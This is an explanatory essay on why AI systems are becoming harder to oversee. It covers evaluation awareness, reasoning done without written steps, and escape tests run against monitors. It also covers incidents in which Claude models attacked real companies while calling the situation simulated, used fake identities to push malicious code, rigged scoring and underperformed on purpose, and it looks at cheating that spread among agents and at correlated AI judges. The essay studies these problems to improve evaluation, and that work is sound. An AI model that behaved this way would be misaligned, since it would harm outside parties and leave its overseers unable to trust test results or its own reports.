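*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, reports tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

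The 96 percent figure alone does not show that Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from real work. Evaluators also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary tasks. If that rate were also 96 percent, the model could not use its suspicion to behave well only during tests. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have shown that frontier models can already distinguish evaluations from real use with high reliability.

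AISI also measured how much models can work out without writing anything down. In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot detect steps the model never writes, so evaluators lose some of the evidence they would use to find out why a model behaved well. However, nobody knows how closely the ability to solve mathematics problems this way is linked to the ability to plan to deceive an evaluator.

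Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. They still have trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another experiment, models tried to leave a simulated sealed environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name reached 32 percent. AISI had turned off Mythos 5.2's safeguards, but the model still refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16 percent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

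### The properties that oversight depends on

AISI had expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. It concludes that oversight depends on properties that current models happen to have and later models may lose.

| Property of current models | What it lets overseers do | How it could disappear |
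|---|---|---|
| They reason in readable text | Read a plan before the model acts on it | New designs could do the reasoning in internal states |
| They have limited ability to game evaluations | Treat good behaviour in a test as evidence | Models recognise tests more often and adjust |
| People can interpret some of their internal activity | Compare what a model writes with what it represents | Models could come to use concepts that people lack |
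| They store memories and exchange messages in text | Check what agents remembered and told each other | Memories could become lists of numbers, or models could keep learning during use |

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the summary that accompanied the report, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. It also lists more than twenty changes that could make them less effective, and warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties involved. The experts disagreed about several of these changes, including whether models will stop reasoning in text, and about whether honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence.

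Interviews can show what experts expect, but not how fast models are changing. AISI's later measurements are stronger evidence, and they moved in the direction the report had predicted. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

### When recognition changes behaviour

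A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake, or behave just as it would have anyway. Anthropic asks for this last response in its written principles for Claude. The model may point out a suspected test, but Anthropic advises it to act as if the consequences may be real.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the company's published results do not reveal how far Mythos 5.2 lives up to this. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32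 percent for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. If awareness only made the model add a remark about the artificial setting, 43 percent would be harmless. If it stopped the model from cheating, the audit would make the model look safer than it is.

A small experiment by an outside researcher suggests that an AI system may cheat less when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a line added to the start of the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

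An evaluator whose test contained a giveaway as clear as that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. But the experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with no deliberate trap, so the low overall cheating rate of about 10 percent that peralice found on a set of honeypots may reflect the honeypots more than the model. Some of the cheating was easy to miss. When a grader marked certain runs as dishonest, peralice first suspected a fault in the grader, because Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing, but the numbers in that account differed from those in the model's own code.

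### Models that took the real world for a test

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents. In each, a Claude model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected to the internet. The models attacked outside companies while looking for the secret data they had to find in the exercise.

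Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed and then entering a security company's database. In its reasoning, it kept describing all this as a simulation. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions.

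In July, Anthropic described these incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models referred to the internet as simulated in their reasoning. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. To learn more, its researchers replayed parts of the incidents and changed what the model saw.

| Model | Change in the replay | Result |
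|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the network was real | It mentioned that the target might be real in 88 percent of replays instead of 11, but still acted outside its environment about 45 percent of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never used its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the next step | It stopped in 90 percent of replays |
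| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40 percent |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged the target 67 percent of the time instead of 69 |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It engaged the target 23 percent of the time |
| Internal research model | Inserted a sentence in its reasoning saying the situation was real | It backed off in every replay, instead of 5.5 percent |

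Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, so it was affected by evidence about permission but not by evidence that the target was real. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. More evidence that the network was real changed what it said but not what it did, which suggests that its claim to be in a simulation was partly an excuse for continuing. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of replies when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise.

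In a separate incident at UK AISI in July, the internet access was deliberate. The institute wanted to give agents the tools a real attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused it.

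AISI then rebuilt the scenario as a simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did not attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also reports similar results for models from other companies.

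They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right after these incidents, because a model that excuses bad behaviour on the grounds that it is in a simulation may do the same when it is wrong about that. But a harmful act in a simulation is weaker evidence than the same act in the real world, because a model that correctly concludes that the exercise is harmless, and would stop if it were not, has done nothing dangerous.

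Newer models did better in Anthropic's own simulations of the incidents. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. Whenever the two newer models took such an action, they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so the company treats the rates with caution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Either explanation would predict a lower rate of attacks in a recognisable simulation.

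### How training uses up a test

A developer who trains a model, tests it, fixes what the test found and tests it again will eventually have a model that passes. A critic of the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's 2025 family of models, objected that this procedure guarantees a pass but not alignment. The released model might be aligned, it might behave well only in the tested situations, or it might be deceptive and have worked out what the tests reward. The critic asked whether a company that had released a deceptive model by mistake would have published a different system card.

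Repeated testing can make a pass much weaker evidence. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a misaligned model has a 20 percent chance of passing and that each round of repairs only gives it another independent chance. Over ten rounds, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A sound model is almost certain to pass at least once too, so an eventual pass lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10 percent to about 9. This is a worst case, because real repairs often do fix something, but a developer cannot tell from the final score how much of the improvement carries over outside the test.

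An Anthropic researcher who had worked on the assessment replied that it relied mostly on adaptive searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, rather than on a fixed list of questions. The researcher also said that the company had not repeated the cycle much for that release. A model is less likely to pass an adaptive search by accident. But the researcher conceded that a developer could still keep training until its best searches found nothing, which would bring back the same problem in a milder form.

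Tests that played no part in training avoid this problem. After the cyber incidents, Anthropic built 12 new scenarios to provoke biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Anthropic had not been closely tracking this tendency while training the newer models, so it could not have trained them to pass this test. The results are fairly good evidence of real progress, although the models may still have recognised the scenarios as artificial. Anthropic has since added scenarios based on the incidents to its routine pre-release testing, so good scores from future models will be weaker evidence unless it keeps some of the scenarios out of training.

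Rewards can make written reasoning unreliable in the same way. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as writing code that does nothing but pass the tests. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Either way, its reasoning would mention fewer shortcuts, so anyone who read only the reasoning would think the penalty had worked. To find out whether it had, the developer would have to look for shortcuts in the work itself.

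Researchers from several AI companies warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the usefulness of written reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that rewarding good reasoning steps might make models safer, and that future research could justify doing so even if the reasoning became less informative. A developer who did this would lose some ability to detect bad behaviour, and would have fewer ways to check whether it had become less frequent, as hoped.

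### Realistic tests and evidence from use

One remedy is to make tests so realistic that a model cannot recognise them. This is possible in principle for a single task, since an evaluator could give the model exactly the text it would see in real use. It is much harder for long tasks, because every file, web page and reply has to be convincing. In Anthropic's simulations, another AI model plays the people involved, and the company acknowledges that messages that sound machine-written can reveal the test.

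Realistic tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI gave its agents genuine internet access to test realistically what attackers could do, and some agents used it against real people. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to monitor evaluations as they run. These precautions prevent harm but can also make it easier for a system to recognise that it is being tested.

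A realistic test also doesn't help if nobody thinks of the right situation to test. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

Data from actual use avoid both difficulties, because the situations are real and users supply the variety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that staged release and live monitoring should become the main means of control.

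Evidence from use comes only after the model has had a chance to do harm, and it is weak on rare events. If monitors see no serious incident in 10,000 independent tasks, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range). At that rate, a model handling a million similar tasks a day would cause about 300 serious incidents daily. A misaligned model might also behave well until an unusual opportunity arose, so even a long clean record might reveal little about what it would do then.

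Somebody also has to find the incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. Its second covered 481 million. A simpler scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them because people could not have read that many. This search found all four incidents and no others as severe.

### Looking inside the model

If a model suspects a test but does not say so, white-box methods might still detect the suspicion in its internal activity. Anthropic tried two such methods on Mythos 5. One describes, in a paragraph of plain English, what the model's internal state appears to represent. The other measures how closely that state resembles the state that usually precedes a particular word.

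In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of them (19 percent), the first method indicated that the model represented the situation as real, although the model expressed no doubt about the simulation in the surrounding text. The second method found signs of words like "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text.

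Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak, because the first method sometimes invents things and the second yields only single words. In some descriptions, the model was "building a justification for continuing", but it was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so these descriptions may only have summarised the text. Both methods supported the same conclusion as the replays, which is more informative because the replays do not depend on interpreting internal activity.

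Researchers can also try to suppress the internal pattern associated with being tested, then run the same test again. If a model that had behaved well began to cheat, its earlier score would not show how it behaves in real use. The comparison needs a control in which researchers disturb an unrelated pattern by the same amount, because any disturbance might make a model behave oddly. If the model still behaves well, it might do so whether or not it is being tested, or the researchers might have suppressed only part of what allows it to recognise the test.

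Taylor and colleagues judge that developers are beginning to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced white-box methods are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them. Developers would also have to avoid training models to produce reassuring internal readings, because those readings could then become as unreliable as written reasoning that developers have penalised.

### Measuring the effect directly

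Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how far a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. They could take tasks from actual use, with the users' permission, and give them to each model with and without signs of testing, or while suppressing its internal recognition of the test. Developers could then publish the difference in behaviour for each new model. On peralice's one task, the difference grew from 4 percentage points for Fable 5.1 to 27 for Fable 5.2. If it kept growing across many tasks and models, the sceptics would be right that better models make tests less informative. Test results would still be usable if the difference stayed small, or if developers could estimate it reliably and allow for it.

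Comparing tests with real cases would work for cheating and other behaviour common enough to count, but not for a catastrophic action that a model might take once in a million tasks, because there would be no real cases to compare.

To check whether a test can detect rare behaviour, researchers could run it on models with known faults. Anthropic did something like this when it recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. The test can therefore detect at least one kind of misbehaving model. But that model attacked even though the prompt had told it that it was in an evaluation, so the result doesn't show whether the test would detect models that behave well when they know they are being evaluated.

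A harder trial would mix sound models with models trained to misbehave only when they see no sign of a test. Evaluators would try to identify the bad models without being told which they were, and the share that passed would replace the invented 20 or 99 percent with a measured figure. That figure would probably be too low, because a fault that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to find than one that training produces by accident.

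## Does an AI evaluator give independent evidence about another AI?

Anthropic relied on Claude to review transcripts of Claude models at work for serious cybersecurity incidents, and the search found only four. That result is reassuring if Claude reliably notices such misbehaviour, but much less reassuring if it shares those models' blind spots.

The last premise of the argument against governing very capable systems is that AI judges are not independent of the systems they judge. Few would deny this altogether, but people disagree about how much a judge's verdict is still worth, and part of the answer can be calculated.

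### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges look for faults in a model's work, and each misses 10 percent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If they tend to miss the same faults, more get past them both. Let p be the share that each judge misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

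p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each judge misses 10 percent of faults (p = 0.1) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both judges miss 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent, of faults. The second judge is still worth having, since it cuts the misses almost in half. But a developer who assumed independence would expect only 1 percent of faults to remain, and would underestimate the true number by a factor of more than five.

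Adding more judges may not help. Suppose 50 faults in 1,000 are invisible to every judge of a certain kind, and each judge also misses 50 of the other 950 at random. Two judges together miss about 53 faults, and the correlation between their misses is a little under 0.5. A third judge reduces the number missed to about 50, and adding more judges of the same kind can't reduce it below 50.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels of AI judges fall short of independence. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct. In one set of 1,000 questions, there were 51 that all nine models got wrong. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, they would on average have all been wrong on fewer than one question.

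A standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. The average correlation on this set was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. On two other sets, the best single model was more accurate than the panel.

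Judges could also fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, and difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any set. Human annotators also make correlated mistakes, but they scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. But judging these questions is very different from checking code or looking for misalignment, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

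Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models and still got about two effective votes. They improved smaller panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing at most two with models that ranked 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their diversity, measured by how differently the judges err, by 25 to 56 percent.

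Replacing a judge with a less accurate one can improve a panel if the new judge's misses overlap less with those of the others. Suppose the first judge misses 10 percent of faults. Adding a second judge that misses 30 percent, independently of the first, leaves 3 percent undetected. Adding one that misses only 10 percent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, leaves 5.5 percent. Li and colleagues could choose good replacements because they knew the right answers. Without those answers, a developer would have trouble telling a usefully different judge from a merely bad one.

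### Models that work on their own tests

A model can affect its evaluation before any judge sees the results. Anthropic discloses in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own abilities.

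Anthropic did not consider the risk of Opus 4.6 tampering with its own tests significant, because it thinks models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected to how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 and other Claude models were doing. Another reader called Anthropic's reasoning circular, because a model that had tampered with its tests would also leave no evidence of bad goals.

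The circularity objection applies to the second reason but not the first, which relies on experience with the training methods. Sabotage would also have required Opus 4.6 to know which change would bias the results and to get staff to accept it. But Anthropic warns that teams under pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

Bias could also arise without bad intent. People usually start debugging when a result looks wrong. If staff ask a model to investigate only its surprisingly low scores, it will remove the errors that lowered them and leave errors that raised other scores. A developer can guard against this by also investigating some high scores and by rerunning a sample of tests on code the model has never edited.

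A later card shows that a model may interfere with scoring when it can. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of Mythos Preview's dangerous capabilities, mainly to look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts or excerpts that Sonnet 4.6 had flagged. In two of them, Mythos Preview had rigged the scoring system to return perfect scores. In another, it found the hidden answers and submitted a less accurate result because a nearly perfect one might look suspicious.

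The researcher caught these cases because an AI judge pointed them out, which counts in favour of AI judges. But nobody at Anthropic read all the transcripts that Sonnet 4.6 passed, so the count of 20 doesn't measure how many cases it missed.

### Judges that share the system's training

A judge that had no part in the tests may still be similar to the model it is judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity by comparing mistakes. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91 percent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this equals the correlation ρ. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count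 as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble one another, but the effect remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent.

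Choosing a judge from another company reduces this problem less than one might hope. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made the same mistakes more often. If this trend continues, AI judges will share more mistakes as people depend on them more. The study used multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, so the trend needs checking on current systems and open-ended work.

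Similarity also matters when one model trains another, because a teacher can do little to correct mistakes it shares with its student. In weak-to-strong experiments, Goel and colleagues found that student models improved more when their teachers made different mistakes than they did.

Anthropic has tested for a narrower problem, leniency by Claude models towards work they believe is Claude's. It had its models grade transcripts in which an AI agent sometimes misbehaved, and told them either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had. A small Claude model unlike any of the graders had produced all the transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it thought the work was Claude's. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured work attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An early version of Mythos Preview favoured it by less than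 0.1 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that the newer models don't respond much to the label but, as a critic of the Opus 4.8 card observed, it doesn't show that they lack shared blind spots. In the Opus 4.8 assessment, Opus 4.7 summarised the new model's training transcripts and scored how well it followed Anthropic's written principles, and a version of Opus 4.7 helped run the automated audits. If both models classify some kind of deception as harmless, Opus 4.7 will overlook it whatever the label, even if it shows no favouritism.

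The UK AI Security Institute and another outside group also tested Opus 4.8, which reduces the concern. But their tests covered fewer scenarios and also used automated tools like those Anthropic uses.

### Agents that copy one another

Two systems can also become alike after training, by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could either break the instructions by cheating to pass the test or honestly report the fault.

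Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of each member's code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model was the same in both cases, so testing one agent at a time would have given a badly misleading estimate of how a team would behave.

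An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but it did not stop cheating from spreading. The rejected code stayed in the record where other agents could read it, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents both take the record as permission to cheat and learn a method from it. The "accepted" label had a large effect, which supports the first explanation, but agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat.

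Some results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A warning from an honest agent often helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Whether agents kept cheating also depended largely on their memory of the conversation. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated.

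Vaid's experiments show how quickly a shared record can make separate agents behave alike. They do not show that AI judges corrupt one another, because the agents were writing code and the reviewer's own judgement seems to have held up. A developer who wants several opinions from AI judges should collect each verdict before any judge sees another's.

### People who can no longer do the work

If AI judges make too many of the same mistakes, a developer can turn to a human reviewer, whose mistakes are probably different. But human reviewers may not be able to judge independently for long. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skill to judge work by doing that work themselves, and that AI systems are now doing it in their place. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, without writing any, may get worse at noticing when a clause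 is missing.

People also tend to trust a system that is usually right. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots missed a system's errors about 55 percent of the time, even though they had the information to catch them. The pilots may have been as skilled as ever, but they had stopped checking. This is a different problem from losing the ability to check, and it can appear on the first day.

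Suppose an AI judge misses 10 percent of faults, and a person examining the same work would independently miss 10 percent. If the person accepts half of what the AI passes without looking, 5 percent of all faults get through unread. The person examines the other half and misses a tenth of the faults there, which adds 0.5 percent. The total is 5.5 percent, the same as for two judges who each miss 10 percent and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. If the person also loses skill and now misses 30 percent, the total rises to 6.5 percent. In this example, inattention lets more faults through than lost skill does, though skill still affects how many faults the person finds in the work they examine.

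The article is an opinion piece and does not measure anyone's skill before and after they began to rely on AI. Its remedy is still sensible. Employers could require reviewers to do some of the work without AI, just as airlines require pilots to fly regularly without the autopilot. This would also show whether the reviewers can still do the work. For work that no human could ever do alone, such practice can preserve only the simpler skills that a reviewer's judgement depends on.

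### Checking a compiler with another compiler

People overcame this kind of dependence in one case from computer security. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that a machine runs. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to a login program. The compiler also recognises its own source code and copies this malicious behaviour into every new version of itself. Someone could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from clean source code would not remove the malicious behaviour, because the infected compiler would do the recompiling.

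David A. Wheeler published a solution in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Call the suspect compiler A, and take a second, unrelated compiler, T.

1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result is a new copy of A. Its binary differs from the suspect one, because T translates code in its own way, but it should do the same job.
2. Use this new copy to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect binary, which A made by compiling the same source.

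An honest A and the copy from step 1 follow the same instructions, so they should turn the same source into identical binaries. If A carries Thompson's trick, its binary contains code that is not in its source, and the two binaries will differ. T can be slow and clumsy, as long as it translates A's source correctly and does not carry the same trick. An attacker would have to corrupt T as well, in a way that targeted A, to escape detection. Wheeler later applied the method to the widely used GNU C compiler.

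Wheeler's method needs only one good, unrelated judge, and that judge can be much worse than the system it checks. But the method also relies on advantages that AI evaluators lack. Compilers have an exactly defined task, so any difference in the final binaries has to be explained, whereas two honest AI judges may disagree about an essay. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. A person still has to read the source to know that it is harmless, and a neural network has no equivalent text to read.

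The threat is also different. Thompson's attacker has to corrupt each compiler separately, so a second compiler makes the attack much harder. But two AI models can pick up the same misconception from the same web pages without anyone trying to corrupt them.

### What counts as unrelated

Most large language models learn from overlapping text through similar methods, and some also learn from one another's outputs. The seven families in Kohli's panel show that having different makers is not enough to make models' evidence independent. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and concluded that such architectures might not add much diversity either. They also found that the trend towards shared mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute to it.

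Even people who set out to build a separate checker can copy a mistake, as the developer of one Lean checker did.

An evaluator that works from different evidence, such as test runs or a log that the model cannot edit, is more likely to make different mistakes. The model also cannot change that evidence by writing persuasively. Some work, such as a theoretical argument, leaves no such evidence, so the developer must again choose among evaluators that learned from much the same texts.

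Independence also depends on the type of fault. Two models might both favor long, polished answers but make quite different arithmetic mistakes, so combining them would help more with checking sums than with judging essays. Mahran's condition, that a new evaluator must detect some difference the existing ones miss, has to be met for the faults that matter to the decision. Knowing which companies built the evaluators is not enough to tell whether it has been met.

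### Evaluators that improve with the system

A fixed evaluator eventually falls behind a system that keeps improving. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes improving the two together. The method, developed mainly at the University of Cambridge, starts with an AI agent that edits its own code. It keeps many versions of the agent and builds on those that score well. The evaluators are also AI agents, and the same process edits them.

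If the evaluator could change at any time, a rising score might only mean that the evaluator had become more lenient. Iacob and colleagues therefore freeze it for a period. At the end of each period, the system compares it with rival evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as mathematical proofs that people have already graded. If a rival does better, the system switches to it and erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

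The results are promising where good answers exist. On a difficult programming benchmark, the agent passed 82.1 percent of new tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for a similar search with no evolving reviewer. The method also reduced a known bias in an AI reviewer of scientific papers, which had accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that one version of the reviewer had accepted and rewarded later versions for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still matched the known decisions on human-written papers 80 percent of the time. However, equal rates are fair only if the two kinds of papers are equally good, which nobody established.

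The proposal is weaker as a source of independent evidence. In the two programming experiments, 83 and 90 percent of the accepted edits changed code that the agent and its reviewer share. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage because one improvement helps both, but a mistake in the shared code can also harm both.

In their proof-writing results, the choice of graders changed which system scored higher. Three AI graders scored the proofs out of 7, and one came from the same search as the new agent. With all three graders, the new agent averaged 4.33 and an older system designed by people averaged 4.07. Without the related grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The uncertainty in the scores is larger than either gap, but a developer who relied on all three graders would have thought the new agent was ahead.

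The fixed set of answers keeps the evaluators reliable in this scheme because the agents cannot change it. In a separate account of the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that it also limits the evaluators to what those answers can measure. They hope to add other objectives and keep the fixed set as a guardrail. If the scheme were used to judge whether a model is misaligned, the first difficulty would be assembling the fixed set, because it would need examples of subtle misalignment that someone had already identified correctly.

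### Counting what both judges miss

The overlap between two judges' findings is not enough by itself to show how many faults they both miss. Engineers sometimes use overlap to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. They estimate the total by multiplying the number one judge found by the number the other found, then dividing by the number both found. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each judge finds 900. Independent judges would have about 810 in common, so the estimate would be 900 × 900 / 810, or 1,000. Together they would have found 990, and the developer would correctly conclude that about 10 were left.

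With a correlation of 0.5, the judges would find 945 faults between them, including 855 that both found. The formula would then estimate a total of about 947. Because more overlap makes the search look more complete, the developer would think only two faults remained when there were actually 55.

Researchers can test whether two judges tend to miss the same errors by planting a known number of them. They could insert 1,000 errors into code, proofs and research papers, mix in sound work to count false alarms, and record which errors each judge misses. If each judge missed 100, both would miss the same 10 or so errors if their misses were independent, and about 55 if the correlation between their misses were 0.5. That difference is too large to be due to chance. With only 100 planted errors and the same miss rate, the expected overlaps would be 1 and 5.5, and chance could easily hide the difference.

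The group could do the same for misalignment, using models with faults trained into them. It should test the pairs that developers use, such as a new model and the predecessor that helps audit it. It should then compare these with pairs from different companies and pairs that include a person or a white-box method.

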